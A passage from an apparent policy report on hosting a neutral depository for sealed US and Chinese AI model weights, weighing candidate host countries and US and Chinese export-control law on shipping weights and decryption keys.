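Austria also has a hosting law, the Amtssitzgesetz (roughly, "seat law"), which replaced a 1977 act on 1 May 2021, according to the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2021). Explanatory notes from the Austrian Parliament describe it as a flexible instrument for attracting international bodies. It has separate sections on international organizations, other international institutions, non-governmental organizations and "quasi-international" organizations. A private foundation could try to qualify under several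 of these categories, but A and B would have to check which ones carry the immunities they need.

Austria could protect the depository without joining it. The Austrian Federal Chancellery says that, under certain conditions, the government may conclude an agreement granting privileges to an organization in which Austria does not participate. It was referring to the International Vaccine Institute, which is based in Seoul and opened a Vienna office in November 2022. The United States and China could use the same route for a depository with only the two of them as members, and Austria would then have no seat on its council and no vote on releases.

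Austria's Constitutional Court might also review the depository's headquarters agreement. The constitution allows the court to review treaties, and in 2022 it decided a case about the headquarters agreement of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization (*TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2022/9/29 SV1/2021*, 2022). That case involved the right to a court under European human rights law, among other provisions, so the depository's arbitration system would matter in Austria too.

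Austria's criminal law has a more embarrassing weakness. It bans secret intelligence work that harms Austria and military intelligence work for a foreign power, but not espionage against international organizations as such. According to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?*, people who spied on the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from Vienna went unpunished. If a Chinese agent paid a technician for information about the American deposit, prosecutors might have to charge other crimes, such as theft or hacking.

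Austria's government presented a reform on 11 November 2026. Spying on the EU or on international organizations would carry up to five years in prison, and the maximum for spying on Austria would rise from five years to ten. Parliament still has to approve the reform (ABC News, *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts*, 2026), and a similar plan in 2024 failed before that year's election. The draft would also criminalize recruiting agents and being recruited. Its targets include "throwaway agents", who are hired for a single job, such as photographing a building, and may not know who the client is (News.at, *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz*, 2026).

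The new offence covers international organizations seated in Austria. A private foundation might not qualify, so A and B should ask for a clause that names the depository. They should also expect many of the best spies to have diplomatic immunity. Austria has been firmer with such spies lately. Since March 2025 it has refused 63 entry visas for diplomats and expelled eight Russian diplomats, and News.at reports that three antenna installations have disappeared from the Russian embassy.

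Austria has also given its investigators more power. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, approved a law that lets them put spyware on phones and computers to read encrypted messages. Messaging companies must help in secret, according to heise online's *Austria*. The power is limited to terrorism, threats to the constitution and espionage, for up to three months with possible extensions, according to The International's *Austrian Parliament Approves Surveillance of Messenger Services*. A suspected theft from the vault would be an espionage case. The police could then have good reason to read an employee's messages, and might learn about a sealed deposit from them. The headquarters agreement should require the police to tell the depository's independent panel, or at least a panel member whom both sides trust, before reading the messages.

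### What EU membership adds

Austria's neutrality is compatible with EU sanctions, which Austria has applied since it joined the union in 1995. New sanctions require the unanimous consent of member governments, so Austria could in principle protect the depository by refusing its consent. Once sanctions are in force, though, Austria cannot exempt the depository by itself. Switzerland has no vote on EU sanctions but can choose which ones to adopt. This choice is more useful to a depository than Austria's veto, because Austria would have to resist 26 other governments at the vote, while the Swiss government could adopt most of a package and leave out the part that affected the depository.

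Export law complicates the return of deposits. EU Regulation 2021/821 controls the export of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It would not stop a deposit from arriving in Vienna, but sending the American model back to California, or uploading it there, would be an export from the EU.

The regulation's common list does not appear to name AI model weights, though the list changes, and related encryption technology may already be on it. Member states can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and can require a licence for an unlisted item that may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. European leaders declared an embargo on arms sales to China in 1989, but it is not clear that such a political declaration counts. A Chinese deposit could therefore be harder to return than an American one, and that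 kind of difference would make China refuse the site.

Austria's own authorities would decide on most licences, so Austria could promise to grant them promptly. It could not promise that the regulation would never apply, because EU law overrides conflicting national law and would also apply to a new headquarters agreement. The IAEA's 1957 agreement is better protected because the EU's founding treaties preserve obligations that a member owed to non-members before it joined. A and B would not get this protection by copying the IAEA's wording, since their agreement would be made after Austria joined the EU.

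There are two ways around this. The EU could write an exemption for the depository into its regulation, which would need approval from the European Parliament and a majority of member governments. Or A and B could agree to test and destroy deposits in Vienna and never move them intact. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so letting an inspector examine a model inside the vault should raise fewer difficulties than shipping it. The regulation's rules on technical assistance might still apply, however.

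### Austria's letter about Anthropic

In June 2026 Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced systems. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it switched the systems off for everyone outside the United States, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* notes that Pröll did not explain how the proposal could be carried out and expected scepticism. The Commission had not publicly replied when The Next Web reported on the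 letter the next day, and no later reply seems to have appeared.

Austria was trying to attract a company, not offering to hold sealed models for rival states. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that Pröll offered Anthropic legal certainty, market access and capital so that Europe would have a frontier developer on its own soil. In the letter, he complained that a market of 450 million people had lost access to innovation overnight. A neutral custodian would not give Europe that access.

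The letter may even count slightly against Vienna. American negotiators could reasonably ask how Austria would behave if the United States cut off access again while an American model was stored in a vault outside the city. Encrypting the model would address that concern better than any assurance from the Austrian government.

### The Netherlands, Luxembourg, Norway and Singapore

The Netherlands has shown that it can protect an international organisation it hosts. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers arrived on diplomatic passports and parked a hire car at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation and sent the four home, and the government made the case public that October.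 The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez does work for the OPCW.

An AI depository would attract at least as much attention. It should have no wireless network, and it should own enough land to keep strangers' cars at a distance. The case also shows the limits of what a host can do, because the Dutch expelled the officers without trying them.

China has reasons to reject the Netherlands as host, however good Dutch counter-intelligence is. The country belongs to the EU and NATO, and it has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China after pressure from Washington. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips. A Chinese official asked to send a model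 to The Hague would think of this dispute well before the city's record of hosting the OPCW.

Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia and the ICRC are the most suitable precedents, and its officials understand the subject. But it belongs to the EU and NATO, its army is very small, and both agreements had to go through parliament. It would make an excellent host for two European states, or for a pilot that stored only hashes.

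Norway is outside the EU and not bound by its dual-use regulation, but it usually follows EU sanctions. Svalbard might tempt A and B because the United States and China are both parties to the 1920 treaty that recognized Norway's sovereignty over the islands and forbids fortifying them or using them for war. However, the treaty gives no immunity to a vault, and Norwegian police and courts have the same authority on Svalbard as in Oslo. Norway is also a founding member of NATO, and its security service regularly names China as an intelligence threat. China accepted Norway's custody of seeds, but that does not mean it would accept Norway's custody of a model.

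Singapore is the serious alternative to Switzerland. It belongs to no military alliance, and American and Chinese defence officials regularly attend its annual security conference, the Shangri-La Dialogue. In 2015 it hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan since 1949, and in 2018 it hosted the first summit between the United States and North Korea. The government already has statutory power to grant immunities to international organizations by order, and with its secure majority it could change the law within weeks if an order were not enough.

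The same speed should worry depositors a little, because a government that can grant immunity quickly would face few obstacles to revoking it. Police in Singapore also have wide powers to search computers and demand decryption. Singapore has hosted fewer treaty bodies than Geneva or Vienna, though the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC has been there since 1993. US warships use its naval base, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. China seems to tolerate both, but it might be less tolerant of the base if its own best model were stored a few kilometres away.

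### Offers so far

No government appears to have offered to host a neutral AI depository. Switzerland has come closest with its interest in digital embassies, but these would hold a guest's own data, not a rival's. Switzerland also plans to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance there in July 2026. Neither event has a known plan for a depository, but the summit would be a good time for the Swiss government to offer one. China has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept it as a custodian.

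The scores below, out of ten, are judgements that assume a US–China agreement. A host gets no more than four if either depositor would probably refuse it, however good its laws are. With Russia as a third depositor, Switzerland would lose several points and Austria nearly as many.

| Host | Score | Reasons for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7 | Both governments already negotiate in Geneva. The Federal Council can grant immunities itself, and no bloc can overrule it on sanctions or exports. It loses points for its freedom to impose sanctions, the possibility of a hostile referendum and the memory of Crypto AG. |
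| Singapore | 6 | Both governments trust it as a meeting place, and it could act fastest. It loses points for its short record with treaty bodies, strong police powers and the US Navy's presence. |
| Austria | 5 | It has the best record with arms-control bodies, and its government can protect an organization it has not joined. EU sanctions and export law could block a return, and spying on the depository may not yet be a specific crime. |
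| Luxembourg | 4 | It has the most relevant agreements and good data centres. China would probably object to its membership of NATO, and EU law raises the same problems as in Austria. |
| Norway | 3 | It is outside the EU and has run the Seed Vault well. It is in NATO, usually follows EU sanctions and treats China as an intelligence threat. |
| Netherlands | 2 | It protected the OPCW skilfully. It is in NATO and the EU, and its chip restrictions and the Nexperia case make Chinese consent very unlikely. |

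## Sending weights or keys abroad under United States export controls

A vault in Switzerland can serve the agreement only if American developers can lawfully send their models there. The main obstacle would be the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most civilian goods, software and technology that leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. As of December 2026, the EAR's control list has no entry for model weights, so a developer could probably send an ordinary unclassified model to Switzerland without a licence. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

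### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, and it created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines what the EAR cover, the category also applied to models that foreign developers had trained abroad on controlled American chips, wherever they wanted to send them. A Chinese company that had trained its model on such chips in Malaysia could have needed an American licence to deposit the model in Geneva.

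The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced it. The bureau removed Category 4E091 at the same time, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

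Private weights are probably still subject to the EAR, because the regulations apply to almost everything of US origin, wherever it is, apart from published material. An item not on the list falls into a residual class, EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted party or a prohibited use. An American model would keep its US origin in the Swiss vault, so if the depository later moved it to Singapore, that would be a "reexport", for which BIS could also require a licence.

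Commerce can also impose a requirement on one company without changing the list, by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are private and usually concern specific customers.

### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

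On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a much broader letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

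The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

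Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

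Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. Members of Congress also had doubts, and wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

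The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained controlled, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He then withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

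By then a customer had sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 act. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, said in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned.

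As a result, no court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could use the same grounds again. Even a short-lived order could seriously damage an escrow agreement. If the United States had promised to deliver its models by 20 June, an 18-day freeze that began on 12 June would have put it in breach, and China would have had to guess whether the freeze was an accident.

### Why weights are a clearer case than online access

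Critics of the June order doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The deemed-export rule applies only if access "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere potential to access technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

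BIS had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. BIS probably lacks that power now, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

Commerce could reply that access to a model may let a rival copy much of its ability through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because Anthropic has warned that Chinese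 laboratories distill its models, and a judge might regard that as a more practical threat than reverse engineering.

None of this would help a developer that wanted to send weights to a depository without a licence. An export under Part 734 includes any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. This covers software and technology, whether carried on a drive in a suitcase or uploaded. Commerce would not have to prove that anyone had looked at the file. The Harvard essay doubts the order against Fable 5 but accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. On that view, the deemed-export rule covers readable weights as well as source code.

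Lutnick's second ground would also apply better to a deposit than it did to Fable 5. If Chinese officials were to help open the vault, Commerce could point to a specific way an American model might reach Chinese military intelligence.

### Sending a sealed file

Encryption gives the developer a way around much of this. Under section 734.18, sending or storing software or technology abroad is not an export at all if it meets four conditions:

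- The material is unclassified. Secrecy law governs classified models.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country in BIS's Group D:5, which contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data that merely pass through such a country over the internet do not count as stored there.

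A sealed deposit in Switzerland, Austria or Singapore could meet all four conditions. To count as end-to-end encrypted, the data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the means of decrypting them. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so an American developer could encrypt its model, lodge the drives in Geneva and keep the key in San Francisco. The depository's staff could then handle the encrypted file without receiving an export. The drives and any encryption hardware would still be subject to their own export rules, but these should be much easier to satisfy.

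Like a data embassy, this arrangement is flawed because only the depositor can open the deposit. China would know that the United States had sealed a particular file on a particular day, and it could treat a refusal to hand over the key as a breach, but it could not see the model.

It is also uncertain whether section 734.18 would protect a developer that had received a letter like Anthropic's. If sending a sealed file is not an export, a licence requirement for exports should not apply to it. But the exclusion exists only in the regulations. The 2018 act defines an export to include sending an item out of the country in any manner, with no exception for encryption. Commerce could argue that a letter based directly on the act covers sealed files too. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the developer's lawyers would want a written answer from BIS before anyone shipped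 a drive.

### When someone abroad holds the key

If the developer gives the whole key to a depository that is only a custodian, a third party has the means of decryption, and the developer has exported the model. The developer might argue instead that the depository is the intended recipient. Sending the file might then not count as an export, but section 734.19 would apply to the key.

That section covers "access information", such as decryption keys and passwords. Anyone who would need a licence to transfer software or technology needs equivalent permission to transfer the key if they know the transfer will lead to an unauthorized release. The developer therefore needs permission to send the key in roughly the cases where it would need permission to send readable weights. It would probably need none for Switzerland today, but the Commerce Department could change that by letter.

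The knowledge requirement leaves some room for argument in escrow. A developer could hand over the key honestly believing that the parties would never open the deposit, since most of them hope to avoid a dispute during the ten years. Commerce would answer that the only purpose of a key in escrow is to make opening the deposit possible. It would be unwise for a treaty to rely on the developer's argument.

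Splitting the key makes the question harder, because the rules do not mention key shares. If the United States, China and the depository hold one share each and any two shares are enough to decrypt, the developer has in effect sent the means of decryption abroad. If decryption requires all three shares and the American share stays in the United States, the developer has a good argument that nobody abroad has the means of decryption. A design with an American veto is therefore easier to defend under US export law, but it is also the design China would like least.

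| Arrangement for an unclassified model | Is sending the sealed file an export? | Does the key need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the whole key in the United States | No | No, because it does not move |
| Holders abroad have too few shares to open the model | Probably not | Probably not, until a missing share leaves |
| Holders abroad have the whole key or enough shares to open the model | Probably yes, unless they count as the intended recipients | Yes, if readable weights would need one |
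| The drives are in China | Yes | Yes, if readable weights would need one |

If the parties have agreed to an opening, there is little doubt that everyone involved knows the last share the American holder sends to Geneva will make the weights readable. If a Chinese inspector then examines them, this counts as a reexport to China under the EAR, even though the model has not left the Swiss vault, because the inspector's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the destination. A licence that covered only Switzerland would not be enough if Commerce also required one for China.

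The depository's own employees raise the same problem. Section 734.20 excuses some releases to a foreign organization's permanent staff, for example if the organization screens them for ties to arms-embargoed countries. But substantive ties to China create a presumption that the employee might divert the technology. The provision would therefore be hard to use for a depository that hired equal numbers of American and Chinese engineers, as China might reasonably demand.

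### Testing a deposit inside the vault

Inspectors may not need to see the weights. They could put questions to the model on a sealed machine and read the answers, as Fable 5's users did. On the critics' view, this would not release any technology to the inspectors. Commerce took the opposite view in June, so the treaty parties should not rely on the critics being right. Either way, somebody would first have to decrypt the weights on a machine in Switzerland, and the developer would probably need any permission required to export them.

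The depository would also need chips for the test, and the November 2026 rule restricts their use. Suppliers must obtain a licence for advanced US chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined computing capacity, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips. One hundred such chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a 4-terabyte model twice over, so a small test facility should stay well below the limit even if it ran Chinese companies' models all day. It should not link its machines to other data centres, because BIS counts linked sites together, and it would have to monitor any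 later expansion, because the rule also covers changes in use. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore in any quantity, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, which makes Singapore somewhat less attractive for tests but does not affect simple storage.

### Licence exception GOV as a model

US law already has special export arrangements for some international bodies. A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions send a controlled item abroad without applying for a licence. Licence exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, covers the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), along with several kinds of government business.

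American suppliers may send goods and software to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, or to its offices in Toronto and Tokyo, for official nuclear safeguards work. The agency can then take them to any country for an inspection if it keeps control of them and brings them back. A similar provision would suit the cameras, seals and test computers of an AI depository. It would be less useful for the deposits, because the IAEA provision does not cover technology, and BIS classified weights as technology in category 4E091. The provision also excludes important kinds of encryption equipment.

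The OPCW provision is closer to what a depository needs, because it covers technology that inspectors learn about during an inspection. A foreign inspector can tour an American chemical plant and talk to its engineers without the plant needing a licence for what the inspector sees and hears. The exception also requires strict protection of confidential business information. A similar provision could let Chinese inspectors watch an American developer seal its model.

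However, the OPCW provision excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. A sample is the nearest equivalent to deposited weights, since it is the inspected country's own material and a foreign organization takes it abroad. The two exceptions mostly help inspectors bring in equipment and get the information they need. A depository would need an exception that covers exporting the weights themselves.

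A lesser-known part of GOV might already permit this. It covers exports that support a US government programme or agreement with a foreign government or an international organization. Congress or another law must have authorized the programme, and the president must be able to control it by other means. The agreement must be in force. The developer would need a contract with a US agency to provide the model, and written permission from the agency's head naming the items, the recipients and any restrictions.

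With a treaty in force and a cooperative administration, a developer could probably meet these conditions without any new regulation. But the depository's legal form would matter, because a treaty organization would fit the term "international organization" and a private foundation with Swiss privileges might not. This weakens the case for a foundation, even though A and B could set one up more quickly.

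A licence exception normally removes licence requirements that come from the control list. Section 744.22, which Lutnick used, is in a different part of the EAR, and an exception helps there only if that part allows it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also place powerful models in 0Y521, a temporary class it uses while deciding how to control a new technology. The only part of GOV that would then apply automatically covers exports by or to a US agency for official business or an authorized international programme. It does not let an agency simply forward a private company's package, so the government might have to take over the deposit as its own.

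### What a lasting exemption would need

In a few pages, BIS could write a better exception that names the depository, covers deposits as well as equipment, and states that is-informed letters do not apply. But a future BIS could remove it just as easily. Part 740 lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and BIS can stop a shipment at any stage.

A change to the definition of an export in Part 734 would be slightly safer than a licence exception, but it would still be only a regulation. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, though the public had until 19 January 2027 to comment. A new administration could repeal the depository's exemption in the same way, perhaps within weeks of taking office.

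A promise from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also not bind the other agencies involved. BIS issued the November rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The Treasury runs its own sanctions, and the State Department controls exports of military technology. A developer exempt from the EAR must still comply with both.

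The parties should therefore insist on an act of Congress before the first deposit. Its central provision might read:

> Sending an unclassified sealed deposit or key share to the Depository is not an export under any law of the United States. Nor is any test, release, transfer, return or destruction that the Depository certifies as authorized. No officer of the United States may prohibit these acts, or require a licence for them, by regulation, order or letter.

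The words "any law" matter because a president who could not use the 2018 act might try emergency economic powers instead. Congress will probably want an exception for emergencies. It should reject one that lets the president alone decide when an emergency exists, because any president who wanted to stop a deposit could then declare an emergency to do so.

A later Congress could repeal such an act, though a later administration could not do so alone. The treaty would not prevent repeal, because American courts apply a newer statute even when it conflicts with an older treaty. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. The act should therefore keep protecting existing deposits after any withdrawal, for a fixed period long enough for the parties to return or destroy them.

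Repeal would not bring back a file that was already in Geneva, and C would have promised to ignore American orders to surrender it. Repeal would mainly harm anything that still depended on people in the United States. If the American share of the key were in Washington, a new government could block an opening by keeping it there. The United States could reduce that risk by lodging its share with a separate holder abroad on the day of signing, under instructions to release it when the agreed panel certifies an opening. American negotiators will resist this, because it gives up the veto that the encryption rules currently favour. Without that arrangement, China would have to trust every future American president to send the last share of the key.

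## Sending weights abroad under Chinese export controls

The rules for sending a Chinese model to the vault are less settled than the American ones. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which covers 23 AI technologies and 17 others in biomedicine and solar power. It contains a draft list of export controls, released for comment, and a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day.

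The draft would revise China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Exporters need a licence to send restricted technologies abroad and may not export prohibited ones, as China Daily reported after a revision in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts the catalogue as one of three main Chinese control documents. The other two are lists of dual-use items, which a developer would have to check separately.

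China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) took comments on the proposed controls until 15 November. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, when licensing would replace it. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, so a developer planning a shipment would need to check whether the ministries have since adopted a final version.

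### Which models the draft would cover

The draft contains numerical tests for restricted technology. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives three examples: more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and capability in the world's top ten. It leaves unclear whether a model must meet all three. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that models above two trillion parameters would face restrictions, which suggests size alone could be enough to trigger them.

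The computing threshold is the same as in the abandoned American category 4E091. A developer could stay under the size limit by training a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test would be harder to avoid, but somebody would have to choose the ranking. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. But if the United States and China had agreed to stop training stronger models, a deposited model might stay in the top ten for years.

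Training data could be a bigger obstacle. The draft would ban the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data security law. The ban would apply whatever the model's size. Models trained on "important data", the next class down, would be restricted.

The ban on exporting models trained on core data would give China a lawful reason to withhold its best model. American negotiators could not easily check whether the ban applied, because they would not have seen the training data. China might also sign in good faith and learn later that one of its laboratories had used a prohibited dataset. The treaty should therefore require China to certify, before either side ships any weights, that its law allows the export of each model it has agreed to deposit. If China cannot certify a model, the two sides could agree to inspect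 it in China, much as the countries that hold smallpox virus accept inspections at home.

Some of the draft's other entries depend on what a system does. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. A frontier model can probably do some of both. I doubt the ministry means to ban every model that can write malware, since it expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. But an official who wanted to stop a deposit could try to read the draft that way.

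The draft excludes technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers. *America's Great Debate "Tears Apart" Silicon Valley* (Yue and Lan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Alibaba was about to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Publication would take those weights outside the controls despite their size. It would also remove most of the reason to deposit them, because anyone could keep a copy and compare its hash with that of the model China was running. The depository would mainly be useful for unpublished models and training records, which the exclusion does not cover.

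### Online access and deployment abroad

CCTV News's *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026) explains how the draft would apply to Chinese AI companies doing business overseas. The main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Letting foreigners use a model through an app, website or programming interface does not count as exporting its technology, nor does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export.

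This is almost the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which treated online access as something the government could license. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models before the company registered anything under the new rules. The Chinese approach is easier to apply to a depository because whether the weights leave China is a yes-or-no question.

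It also allows a weaker form of inspection without any export. American inspectors in Geneva could query a model running in China to learn what it could do. But they would have to trust that it was the declared model, and China could cut the connection during a dispute. A test inside the vault would avoid both problems, but it would require running the weights on a computer abroad, which looks very much like the overseas deployment that the draft would control.

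The draft probably would not stop a Chinese company from selling finished chips for the depository's test computer, because it does not cover products made with most of the listed technologies. Chinese chips could be a useful alternative if American chip controls made the depository's hardware hard to buy.

Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's explanation mentions encryption. American rules exclude some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export, but a Chinese developer should not assume that encrypting a file has the same effect in China.

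### Registering a sealed deposit

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an exporter of any technology in the announcement's annex must register before sending it. The form records the exporter, recipient, destination country, intended use and value of the export. One form can cover several technologies going to the same recipient in one export, so a developer could probably register its weights and training code together.

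The exporter decides for itself whether the annex covers its technology. The announcement lists four situations that require registration, and none of the first three clearly covers custody without a right to use the technology.

| Situation | Why a deposit might not count | Why it might count |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter transfers ownership abroad | The developer still owns the model | The deposit contract might give the depository ownership of the copy |
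| The exporter licenses technology for use abroad | The depository may store the file but not run it | The developer may have agreed that inspectors can run the model abroad after an accusation of cheating |
| A foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller | The developer keeps the original, and the depository cannot read the copy | Foreign holders may have enough key shares to open the copy without China |
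| The ministry requires registration by notice or other means | The announcement does not mention custody | The ministry could add it at any time |

On the narrow reading, the developer has only stored encrypted weights abroad. Nobody there has bought the model or gained permission to use it, and nobody there can decrypt it. This is a good argument if the whole key stays in China, but then the deposit is of little use to the United States.

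The broad reading is based on the purpose of storing the model abroad, which is to let someone there open and test it if China comes under suspicion. If the United States and the depository hold enough key shares to open the model over China's objection, the ministry could reasonably call that foreign control from the day the shares leave. If opening also requires a share that China keeps, the narrow reading is much stronger. US export law favours an American veto over opening for much the same reason, so each country has a legal reason to keep the veto that the other most wants it to give up.

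I think the developer should register under either reading. The announcement says the situations requiring registration "include" these four, so the list may not be complete, and even a good argument against the first three might not be enough. Registration also seems quick. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account has an interest in making the system look easy, and an open release is a more familiar transaction than a secret deposit, but it is still encouraging that two companies completed the process within a week.

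Once the catalogue takes effect, however, an official could cite the registration form as the developer's admission that custody is a technology export and needs a licence. The ministry could remove that risk by naming treaty deposits under the fourth heading and stating that registration does not classify them as a transfer, a licence or a change of control.

The duty covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. A deposit could easily take several weeks if the drives went first and the key shares followed, and a similar new rule could stop it halfway. It is safest to get permission for the file, every key share and any later test before the first drive leaves China.

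### Getting a licence for restricted technology

If the ministries adopt the draft, a developer with a restricted model will first have to determine whether depositing it counts as a technology export. China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export define a technology export as a transfer of technology abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Sending a sealed model to a custodian under a security treaty is not obviously any of these. But the regulations also cover "other" ways of transferring technology, and a ministry worried about a frontier model would probably interpret that to include a deposit.

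The ordinary licensing procedure under those regulations has two stages:

1. The developer applies to the commerce authorities, which review the technology with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the developer hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract.
2. The developer submits the signed contract. The authorities have 15 working days to check that the export is genuine and decide on the licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue it.

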